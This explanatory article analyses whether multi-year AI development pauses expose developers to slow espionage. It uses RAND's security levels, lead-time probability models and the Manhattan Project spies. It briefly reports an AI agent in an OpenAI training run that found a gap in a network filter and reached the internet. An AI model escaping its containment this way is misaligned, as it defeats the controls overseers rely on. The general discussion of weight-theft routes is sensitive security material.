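# Long-lead espionage against AI developers during multi-year pauses

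## AI pauses, model weights and slow espionage

Long-lead espionage is spying that takes many months or years of preparation to yield anything. For example, an intelligence service might get its own person hired, tamper with equipment being shipped to the target, or win over an employee across several years. Companies that build advanced AI are attractive targets for it because their most valuable product is a set of files that a thief can copy.

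Long-lead espionage bears on the debate over whether AI developers should pause, and for how long. A developer that pauses may hold a powerful model that it neither releases nor improves, and a foreign state may badly want that model. One view is that a pause of several years gives the state time for methods that a pause of a few weeks would rule out. Another is that the spies are in place before any pause begins, so its length makes little difference. A third is that extra years help the defender more than the thief.

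### What a thief would take

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Although they can fill terabytes of storage, they are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

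Stolen weights are valuable because they spare the thief the work of training a model, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained in its report on securing weights. Training from scratch takes computing power, data and accumulated know-how. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. Running the model also takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are dated, but the asymmetry remains because the developer pays for training once and every copy benefits. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out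 in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres.

Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or the resulting model better. These help a thief build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only a finished one. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, considers these secrets even harder to protect than weights because they can amount to a couple of lines of code. RAND makes a similar point about architecture, which an engineer can memorize and which many more employees need to know.

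Stealing model weights means moving terabytes out of a guarded data centre, which leaves traces that a monitoring system may catch, whereas an employee can take a training method home by remembering it. Outsiders have had some success too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the leading companies' defences, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

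### Pauses of days, years and decades

A pause is a period in which a developer or country deliberately stops advancing or releasing its most capable models. Pauses vary widely in length and seldom stop all work.

The real pauses from 2026 are short. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models the company meant to release. The company cited a security incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Engineers spent the two weeks hardening the research environments and testing them with attacks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold afterward, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company gave no start or end date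 for the two-week pause, but Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), places it in July.

The next pause began on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run found a gap in a network filter and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), stopped all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, when it said that training was running again with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*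 (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

Multi-year pauses have so far only been proposed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do. *First look* (Axios, 2026) summarises the plan as an agreement among the major powers to slow down so that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives only in 2040. In the story, the United States and China make the deal in 2029 and temporarily halt frontier research. They then let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models, under a ceiling that both governments raise together.

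The main pause runs from 2035 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a stop at about the level of the top human geniuses. Nobody trains anything smarter, but the existing models keep running in vast numbers. They work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), medicine, the economy and much else. Alexander allows about ten years for this stage, but that conflicts with the handover of some government powers to AI, which he puts around 2040. The scenario's own dates imply five years. Throughout the pause, the weights would be in daily use in data centres open to inspection by both sides, which matters to a spy because weights in use are harder to protect than weights in storage.

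The same document also sketches Plan S, under which every frontier developer would stop building stronger AI. Its supporters hope this complete halt would gain more than 25 years. Preparation for an eventual restart would continue through talks about the terms, better tools for monitoring what others are doing, and wider public understanding of the risks. The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously but recommends Plan A, because it expects that such a long halt would break down, or that a hidden project would get ahead, before the world is ready.

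Both of OpenAI's pauses were unilateral, meaning that one developer stopped while its rivals carried on. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) noted that Anthropic said in August it had no need to slow down. A country can also pause unilaterally, though President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Plans A and S are coordinated pauses, in which the leading rivals agree to pause together, usually with checks on compliance. No such agreement exists. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Trump and China's President Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, which falls well short of a pause.

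A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors every week, so it has strong reasons to keep the pause short. A coordinated pause can run for years, but only while the agreement survives. Alexander compares it to arms control, where the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades but the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A pause planned to last five years could therefore end much sooner, and an intelligence service deciding whether to begin a slow operation would have to guess its actual length.

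The likely thief during a unilateral pause is a rival that is still developing AI, while during a coordinated pause it may be a party to the agreement that wants an advantage in case the deal fails.

### Attackers and defences

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the category with the same number. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. OC3 covers crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers standard operations by the leading state agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize, and a state that would spend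 years stealing one company's model probably belongs there. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that the necessary measures might take around five years.

The most recent public estimate, from *Closing the AI Security Gap* (about May 2026), puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. A year earlier, Thiergart estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Neither estimate is based on published measurements. Thiergart called hers a personal estimation, and the essay only asserts the level, though it credits Anthropic with a few controls that belong to SL4 or come close to it.

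Both estimates also predate the security improvements OpenAI made during and after its pauses, so the true level may now be higher. But that work mostly aimed to keep AI models contained, and RAND warns that extra strength against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. SL3 is meant to stop "insider threats", but it may not stop a planted employee backed by an intelligence service, who is a harder opponent than the disgruntled employees and similar insiders RAND has in mind.

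### How a slow operation unfolds

Three kinds of long-lead operation matter for AI developers. A planted employee is already working for an outside power when hired. An implant is a hidden alteration of hardware or software that gives an outsider access or information. A cultivated source is an existing employee whom an intelligence service wins over gradually. All three fit within RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, which puts candidate placement under human intelligence, alongside bribery and extortion, and has a separate category for attacks through equipment, code and vendors. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what is feasible in these areas, but largely agreed about ordinary hacking.

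All three kinds of operation pass through the same phases. In the preparation phase, the service picks its target and finds a suitable person or supplier. Next, it gains a position. The recruit gets the job, the altered component goes into a machine, or the employee accepts a relationship that has begun to involve obligations. The waiting phase is often the longest and the hardest to speed up. A new hire may start far from anything secret and need promotions or transfers to get near it. An altered component is useless until the machine around it handles something valuable, and a source may be friendly for a long time before being willing to help. The final phase, yield, is the first delivery of something useful. An operation's lead time is the period from the decision to start it until that delivery.

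A quick intrusion skips most of the steps of slow espionage. The attacker finds a weakness in a running system, gets in and takes what is there. Such attacks have become much faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. It also reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company began its limited release, through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. As far as is publicly known, they were able to use the model but did not obtain its weights.

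Some operations that look slow have a short lead time. According to RAND, most advanced state-backed intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, but an intruder who steals files in the first week and then remains for three years had a lead time of only a week. A volunteer, an insider who offers secrets to a foreign power without having been cultivated, requires almost no preparation by the receiving service. A state can also shorten an operation by preparing in advance. RAND notes that state services build and maintain tools for use against many targets, so some of the preparation may be complete before they choose a particular company.

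Work done in advance is what makes the length of a pause hard to interpret. The part of the lead time that has already passed when a pause begins is the operation's head start. If *L* is the lead time, *H* the head start and *P* the length of the pause, the operation yields something before the pause ends only if

*L* − *H* ≤ *P*.

A hypothetical three-year operation that began on the first day of a pause would be far too slow to finish during either of OpenAI's pauses, but it would finish two years before the end of the pause that Plan A describes. If it began two years before a pause, it would need only one more year, so even a twelve-month pause would be long enough. If it began almost three years before, it could finish during a two-week pause.

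## The view that a long pause allows operations a short one rules out

Suppose a foreign state has no head start because it takes no interest in a developer until the pause begins, and it starts its operation that day. The condition *L* − *H* ≤ *P* then reduces to *L* ≤ *P*, so the operation yields a benefit only if its lead time is no longer than the pause. The view that long pauses encourage slow espionage rests on this comparison and has four premises.

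1. Some espionage operations take years to yield anything.
2. An intelligence service starts one only if it expects the yield to arrive while it still matters.
3. A brief pause ends before such an operation can yield anything.
4. A multi-year pause lasts long enough for it.

If all four hold, a multi-year pause exposes a developer to operations that a brief pause would rule out. Nobody has published the full argument in this form, but several writers have published parts of it, mostly while discussing other subjects.

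### Published parts of the argument

The least controversial part of this view is that some operations take years. RAND defines its top category of attack, OC5, as roughly the work of 1,000 experts "spending years" on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that the state has developed over decades. The definition gives no number of years. RAND's evidence on human spies is also thin, since only two of the 32 experts it interviewed specialised in insider threats.

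The nearest published claim to this view, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that the risk of a hidden AI project grows with the length of the pause. Theft is similar because it also takes time and benefits when the other side stops advancing. But a spy may need only a job at the developer, while a secret project needs chips, electricity and buildings that inspectors might find.

The closest analogue to the condition *L* ≤ *P* is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026). The paper models two countries that agree to pause while one is six months behind the other, and works out when the follower would gain by secretly resuming development. The follower overtakes only if it reaches the leader's frozen level before the leader restarts, either because it has discovered the cheating or because the agreed pause has run out. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower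 needs 12 months from the start of the pause to reach that level. A secret programme begun on the first day of a nine-month pause would therefore run out of time, but in a two-year pause it would succeed unless the leader caught it early enough. Gan lists an earlier scheduled restart among the remedies for a pause that has become too risky.

The comparison with espionage is limited because the follower in Gan's model secretly trains its own AI and steals nothing. The time the follower needs also shrinks as the pause continues, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding computing power. Espionage has no obvious equivalent, since a planted employee is not promoted sooner when the employer buys more chips.

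### Whether weights in use can stay safe for two years

An online exchange between the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a commenter who writes as jbash is relevant to the claim that a multi-year pause is long enough for such operations. Greenblatt had called for security good enough that a top-priority Chinese effort would probably fail to steal the weights within two years. The commenter, who mentions having worked in formal security, replied that nobody could provide this. At first jbash misread "top priority" as a priority of the whole Chinese state, when Greenblatt meant one of the year's most important cyber operations, roughly RAND's OC5. Although jbash accepted that this was a smaller threat, they still thought it unreasonable to expect a file that is in use to stay safe from such an effort for two years.

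Part of the objection, based on jbash's experience, is that organisations that ask for very high security refuse the measures it requires, then adopt a weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. Of RAND's measures, jbash expected companies to reject network isolation and the restrictions on suppliers. A government that imposed these measures as a condition of a pause might get further than a company acting alone. But jbash also thought that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and doubted that its measures would be enough even if a company adopted all of them.

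In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage rejects this kind of pessimism but lists the cases that make it appealing. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged the Natanz uranium enrichment complex, which Iran had taken very serious steps to protect.

Such cases make it believable that a determined state would succeed within two years, but neither they nor anything jbash wrote shows that it would fail within six months. A steady risk of just under 1% a month adds up to about a one-in-five chance of theft over two years, so a developer could miss an 80% standard even without a slow operation. The words "in use" fit Plan A, but a developer could make theft harder by taking its best model out of service and locking the weights away, though it would then lose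 the model's work.

### Lead times compared with a steady risk

The claim that a short pause is much safer depends on how lead times vary. No one can measure this for model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, don't show how long a state would need to reach guarded weights. The figures below are therefore illustrative.

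Suppose that half of all slow operations yield something within 24 months. Suppose also that lead times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the lead time follows the familiar bell curve. This is a common choice for durations because it excludes negative times and allows for a few very long ones. Let the standard deviation of the logarithm be 0.5, so that about two thirds of operations take between 15 and 40 months. The chance that an operation fits into a pause of *P* months is then

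Φ( ln(*P*/24) / 0.5 ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a 12-month pause, ln(12/24) is −0.69, and dividing by 0.5 gives −1.39. About 8% of the curve lies below that point. The same calculation gives 0.3% for six months, 50% for 24 months and 97% for 60 months.

These are the chances that the operation would finish in time, assuming it works. Even with enough time, it may fail because the recruit never gets the right job or someone notices the altered component.

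By contrast, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger of keeping a powerful AI model running as a constant monthly risk, which builds up for as long as the model exists. A risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. There is a precedent in writing about intelligence. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, Swire (2015) argued that secrets which would once have lasted 25 or 50 years have become more likely to leak. A literal half-life implies a constant monthly risk, as with radioactive atoms. Weights with a half-life of 24 months would face a 16% chance of theft during a six-month pause.

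The table compares the two patterns. It also includes a version of the lead-time pattern with the same median but a standard deviation of 1.0, so that two thirds of operations take between 9 and 65 months.

| Length of pause | Lead times close to 24 months | Lead times widely spread | Constant monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3% | 8% | 16% |
| 12 months | 8% | 24% | 29% |
| 24 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
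| 60 months | 97% | 82% | 82% |

The example is set up so that all the columns agree at 24 months. If lead times are close to 24 months, a five-year pause is more than 300 times as risky as a six-month one. If the monthly risk is constant, it is only about five times as risky, because risk accumulates from the first month. For a two-week pause like OpenAI's first one, the chance is practically zero with those lead times and about 1.3% with constant risk.

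In the middle column, where lead times vary a great deal, the risk in a short pause is no longer negligible, and by 60 months the result is the same as under constant risk. This weakens the view, because a state that can choose among many methods, some slow and some fairly quick, might face a similar spread. The claim that a short pause rules out slow operations is therefore much stronger for a method that always takes about two years than for espionage in general.

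Real developers face quick attacks and slow operations at once, so the four premises need a further condition. A long pause adds much risk from slow espionage only if the developer already blocks most quick attacks. Suppose quick attacks carry the constant risk in the last column. Over five years they would have an 82% chance of success, and a slow operation from the first lead-time column would add only 17 percentage points. If quick attacks instead carried a risk of 0.1% a month, their chance of success over the same period would be about 6%, and the slow operation would add 91 points.

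The length of a pause matters much less for secrets that a thief can get without a slow operation. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay calling for much tighter security at AI companies, claims that a spy could pick up algorithmic secrets by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. The essay is polemical, but if it is even roughly right, a foreign intelligence service would not need a multi-year pause to learn how a developer trains its models.

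### Whether the end of a pause is a deadline

The worked example assumes the operation is worthless unless it succeeds by the last day of the pause. That assumption fits an intelligence service that wants a particular model because the developer is holding it back. When the pause ends, the developer may release the model or train a better one, and the old weights may lose much of their value. How much they lose, and whether they also lose some during the pause, depends on what the thief wants them for.

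Gan has the same difficulty. In one calculation, a follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of ability first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Similarly, weights that arrive in month 30 of a three-year pause are worth stealing only if the thief can do something important with them in the remaining six months, or if they stay useful after the restart.

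Some operations can continue after the pause ends. An employee who needs two years to gain access to the most sensitive systems can keep working after a six-month pause, and may then reach a newer and better model. An intelligence service that places someone in an AI company probably wants access for many years, so a short pause would do little to discourage it. The end of the pause is a more realistic deadline for a compromised component that gives access only to the machines holding one model, since the developer may retire those machines or put the next model elsewhere.

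Even where the deadline is real, a short pause makes slow espionage a bad investment for most services but doesn't rule it out, because a service may accept poor odds for a large enough prize. Suppose an operation costs $1 billion, RAND's upper figure, and is certain to work if it has time to finish. If lead times are close to 24 months, the stolen model would have to be worth more than about $360 billion to justify starting at the beginning of a six-month pause. The figure falls to $12 billion for a 12-month pause, $2 billion for 24 months and just over $1 billion for 60. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its military standing might well pay for the one-in-twelve chance of success in a 12-month pause. A cheaper operation, such as placing a single employee, needs a much smaller prize.

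### More attempts at an unchanging target

A longer pause also leaves time to try again. Suppose each attempt takes 24 months and has a 30% chance of working. A 24-month pause allows only one attempt, while a 60-month pause allows two in sequence, which raises the chance of at least one success to 51%. In practice, the second attempt may go better because the service has learned from the first, or worse because a failure that the developer notices will lead to searches and stricter rules.

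An impatient service does not have to wait for one attempt to fail. It can run several at once, and these add up even in a short pause. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, gives an example in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each one, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is still almost two in three. (Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.)

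Nevo's 2% is a risk per person and does not depend on time, but a long pause can increase the number of people with access. If a fifth of the 50 leave each year and the company replaces them, about 100 people will have had access by the end of a five-year pause. With the same 2% risk per person, the chance that none of them leaks falls from a little over a third to about 13%. A company could avoid most of this increase by leaving posts empty or by giving fewer people full access from the start.

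A pause also gives spies a fixed target. When a company is developing at full speed, an intelligence service that spends two years trying to get a particular model may find that the company has replaced it several times. During a pause, the best model on the first day is still the best two years later, so the service can keep the same target and use what it learned from a first attempt in a second.

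However, only the model stays the same during a pause. The developer can still move the weights to different machines, reorganise staff and change who has access. OpenAI used its two-week pause to harden its research environments, and a longer pause would leave time for much larger changes. An operation that relies on one machine or one team could therefore lose its access to the weights, even though the weights haven't changed.

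### Announced end dates and rolling extensions

An intelligence service can judge whether an operation fits within a pause only if it has some idea how long the pause will last. Under a plan with fixed dates, like Plan A, it would know five years before the restart that a two-year operation had time to succeed. It could also schedule several operations to produce results at different times.

A fixed end date helps the developer too, because new operations have less and less time to finish before the restart. With lead times close to 24 months, an operation that starts three years into a five-year pause has a 50% chance of finishing in time. One that starts after four years has an 8% chance, the same as one that starts at the beginning of a 12-month pause. If the service believes the date, it has little reason to start a slow operation in the final year.

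OpenAI announced the end of each of its pauses only afterwards, so outsiders could not know the end date in advance. That makes it hard to plan an operation around a pause, though these pauses were too short for a slow operation to finish anyway.

A government might try to get the benefits of a long pause while making it look short, by announcing three months at a time and renewing the pause whenever a term ran out. A foreign service that took each announcement at face value would never expect the pause to last more than another three months, so it would never start a two-year operation. The pause could then last five years and attract no more slow espionage than a three-month one.

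A service that watches the renewals will probably learn from them. Suppose it needs 24 months, which means the current three-month term plus seven renewals. Suppose also that it begins with no idea how likely each renewal is, and treats every probability from zero to one as equally plausible. After *n* renewals, the chance it should give to seven more in a row is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 8).

On the first day, that chance is 12.5%. It rises to 42% after a year and four renewals, and to 56% after two years and eight renewals. Short terms discourage the service at first, but each renewal makes the next few look more likely. By the second year, the service has good reason to plan for a long pause, whatever the official end date.

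The service may not even need to wait for a pattern of renewals. If a government says it will resume development once researchers have solved a problem that most of them expect to take years, the service can expect a long pause even if each term is only three months. In a coordinated pause, the foreign state may also be one of the parties that decide on each renewal. It would then know its own intentions and could estimate the length of the pause better than the company it is spying on.

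Early costs also matter, because an operation that needs most of its money at the start is a poor investment when the pause might end in three months. If the first steps are cheap, the service can take them, watch what happens and spend more only if the pause continues. Placing an employee probably suits this approach better than altering hardware, since the employee can work for the company and draw its salary while the service waits. Rolling extensions are therefore most likely to deter operations with high early costs, and only during the first year or so.

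Expecting a pause to end soon can also lead a developer to put off its own slow projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A company that expects to resume work in three months has little reason to start such a project, and if it keeps expecting that for five years, it may reach the end of the pause with only the defences it could build in a few months.

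## The view that the spies are in place before the pause begins

No capable intelligence service would wait until an AI developer paused to start spying on it, although assuming so makes the risk easier to calculate. If the service thought a company might build the most powerful AI in the world, it would have started years earlier, whether or not anyone was talking about a pause. The slow part of its espionage might already be over when the pause began, in which case a two-week pause would be nearly as dangerous as a five-year one.

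A developer that keeps a strong model to itself is a tempting target, and leading developers do this all the time, not only during a pause. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article that predates OpenAI's pauses, argues that the greatest risk to the United States is the theft of these internal models, not public ones such as ChatGPT. Its examples are future releases still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research. A company working at full speed has both, so a foreign service has good reason to be inside it before a pause begins.

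### Access that outlasts a model

A thief who wants one particular file has to reach it before it becomes obsolete, but rapid turnover of models does little to hinder a spy who wants lasting access. An engineer who maintains the systems that store a developer's weights will handle this year's model and its successors. A spy in that job has spent years getting hired, earning trust and moving to the right team, and does not have to repeat those steps whenever the company trains a new model.

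Some kinds of access carry over from one model to the next better than others. A cultivated source keeps the relationship with the foreign service, while an implant may be lost with its machine. But if a developer gives each model its own small team, a source who worked on one model could lose access to the next.

If the access does carry over, the spying operation may already be mature when a brief pause begins. The spy could copy the held-back model in the first week, if it is feasible to get terabytes out of the building at all. But the same spy could have copied it the week before the pause, in which case the pause has neither protected the developer nor done much to cause the theft.

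### The worked example with a head start

The lead-time example can include work done in advance. It keeps the same lead times, clustered close to 24 months. If the operation began *H* months before the pause, the chance that it is ready by the end of a pause of *P* months is

Φ( ln((*H* + *P*)/24) / 0.5 ).

For a head start of 24 months and a two-week pause, *H* + *P* is about 24.5 months, which gives a chance of about 52%. The table shows the chance for other pauses and head starts, again on the assumption that every operation works if it has enough time.

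| Length of pause | No head start | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | about 0% | 9% | 52% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0.3% | 28% | 67% | 95% |
| 12 months | 8% | 50% | 79% | 97% |
| 24 months | 50% | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| 60 months | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two years of preparation before the pause raise the chance that espionage succeeds from almost zero to 52% for a two-week pause, but only from 97% to 99% for a five-year pause. With that head start, a five-year pause is about twice as risky as a two-week one. Without it, the five-year pause is a huge number of times riskier.

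With a 24-month head start, half of all operations are ready on the first day of the pause. A two-week pause adds less than two percentage points to that share, while a five-year pause adds 49. The longer pause therefore still carries about twice the risk, which is a large difference. Choosing two weeks over five years would not stop the operations that are already mature, but it would avoid almost all of the rest. The length of the pause stops mattering much only when the head start is about twice the typical lead time. With a 48-month head start, 92% of operations are ready at the outset, and a five-year pause adds only eight points.

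Both views can therefore accept the same lead times and the same formula. What they dispute is the size of the head start.

Intelligence services' head start may be large. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the importance of AI developers obvious. A service that started then would have had almost 46 months to prepare before OpenAI's pause began in September 2026, which gives it a 90% chance of being ready. Plan A's main pause would not start until 2035, more than twelve years after ChatGPT's release.

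The time since a service began can overstate its progress, though, because operations fail. A service that began in 2022 may have little left except experience if its recruit resigned in 2025. A sensible service would run several operations and stagger them. If three began 12, 24 and 36 months before a pause, and all are bound to work eventually, the chance that at least one is ready on the first day is 90%. If each has only a 30% chance of ever working, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts, that chance falls to 37%, then climbs to 65% by the end of a five-year pause. The length of the pause therefore matters more when operations can fail, even for a service that prepared well.

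### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The main historical test of this view is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. It ran in secret for about three years, from 1942 to the first detonation in July 1945. It was a crash programme, not a pause, but it shows how quickly a foreign service can get inside a closely guarded project when it already has a network.

Soviet intelligence heard of British and American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build it. The tip probably came from John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British official, according to the US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. In the United States alone, hundreds of people were giving secret information to the Soviet Union.

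Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined British atomic bomb research in 1941, offered his services to Soviet intelligence late that year and soon began passing on what he learned. He moved to New York with a group of British scientists in late 1943, and in August 1944 he reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. There he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives, and gave his Soviet contacts detailed information about weapon design. According to an essay on the Nuclear Secrecy blog, his colleagues were completely surprised to learn that he was a spy. He returned to Britain in 1946, kept spying from inside the British programme, with interruptions, and did not confess until January 1950.

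Theodore Hall had no such history with Soviet intelligence. He graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos in 1944 as its youngest scientist. According to the Nuclear Museum, he walked into the Communist Party's office in New York that October and eventually met a military writer for a Soviet newspaper. OSTI dates his first contact with Soviet intelligence to November. Hall handed over a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the implosion bomb. He had been at the laboratory for less than a year, and the Soviets had spent no time winning him over.

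Hall's secrets reached the Soviets before Fuchs's did, according to Smithsonian Magazine. That must refer to secrets from Los Alamos, because Fuchs had been reporting on British research since 1941. Measured from his first offer to spy, Fuchs's lead time was therefore very short for British secrets but about three years for those from Los Alamos, the laboratory that mattered most.

The project, which lasted about three years, lost its central secrets to one existing source and one volunteer, neither of whom knew about the other. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) counts four spies at wartime Los Alamos. The other two were David Greenglass, an Army machinist whose brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg already ran a Soviet spy ring, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

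Much of this fits the view that spies are in place before a pause begins. Fuchs's access carried over from British research to Los Alamos and then to the post-war British programme, so Soviet intelligence did not need to place him anywhere. OSTI judges that, given the existing network and the number of communist sympathisers, it was "highly unlikely" that anyone could have kept spies out. If the Americans had paused the project in early 1945, even for a fortnight, Soviet sources would have been at Los Alamos throughout.

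A freeze in 1943 would have gone differently, because Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not arrive at Los Alamos until 1944, about two years after the Army took charge. Until then, the Soviet Union had to rely mostly on people elsewhere. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the historian John Earl Haynes says the KGB spent several frustrating years trying to approach Americans whom Moscow had named, and never succeeded with any of them. For a couple of years, most of its successes came from Britain.

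American counterintelligence also found some of the spies. In February 1943 it learned of Soviet attempts to contact physicists at a laboratory in Berkeley. It put the physicists under surveillance and had some of them drafted into the military, away from sensitive work. A year later the FBI identified several employees of a Chicago laboratory as suspected sources, and they lost their jobs at once. In *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Klehr and Haynes describe how the FBI and Army intelligence also identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey as a Soviet spy and watched the officer who ran him.

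The Soviet head start came more from a large pool of sympathisers than from careful planning. Some of them happened to end up in the right place and came forward. Germany had no such pool. It tried to build a large spy network in the United States during the war, but the Americans caught most of its agents quickly and none got into the Manhattan Project. A modern intelligence service may be closer to either position, and outsiders are unlikely to know which.

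The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. Fuchs and Hall stole knowledge, which a physicist can carry in his head or on a few sheets of paper, so they are better models for the theft of algorithmic secrets than for the theft of weights. The Manhattan Project was also growing fast and moving people around, which helped bring spies in. Greenglass spent only a few weeks at another site, Oak Ridge, before the Army sent him to Los Alamos. A paused developer might hire very few people. Three years is also a long pause by the standards of this debate, so the case alone cannot show that a short one would be just as dangerous.

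### Signs that AI developers are targets now

Foreign intelligence services are interested in AI companies. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Times published an account of state espionage against the biggest technology companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it and quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that states target these companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Recent cases include a Russian charged with stalking employees of the data company Palantir, and a recording device in an OpenAI meeting room.

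The companies are also spending money on the problem. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 as of mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

Constantin quotes from the filing Anthropic made with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The company wrote that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The filing also covers the risk that state-backed actors or competitors will pressure employees after they join.

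Companies use the warnings in a stock-market filing to list almost anything that might later upset investors, so the warnings need careful reading. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list includes human extinction and its chief executive's reputation. The statement about false identities deserves more weight than most because it concerns something that had already happened. But the quoted words do not show whether anyone sent the applicants, or who did, and some people apply under a false name because they want the salary.

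Reports from security firms also support this view. CrowdStrike judged that hackers linked to China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal passwords. The group targeted AI policy experts, who would not normally have access to model weights.

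### Targeting and access

Someone who thinks the length of a pause matters can accept all of this evidence and still doubt the conclusion. Applying for a job under a false name is an early step, and an applicant whom the company has spotted has made little progress. The stolen passwords belonged to people outside the developers. These cases show that foreign services are trying, but no public evidence supports the much stronger claim that they have mature access to weights.

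The lack of public reports of spies is weak evidence that there are none, however, because successful spies stay hidden. Historians confirmed Seborer as the fourth Los Alamos spy only in September 2019, more than seventy years after the war (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*). Hall's name did not become public until the mid-1990s. If someone copied a leading model's weights in 2026, the public might not find out for a long time.

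The developers' own defences give little reassurance. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, slightly lower than the estimate from May. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that Anthropic had conceded much of this in August, when its risk report described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown hacking methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A company whose safeguards don't cover these threats can't rule out that a spy is already in place.

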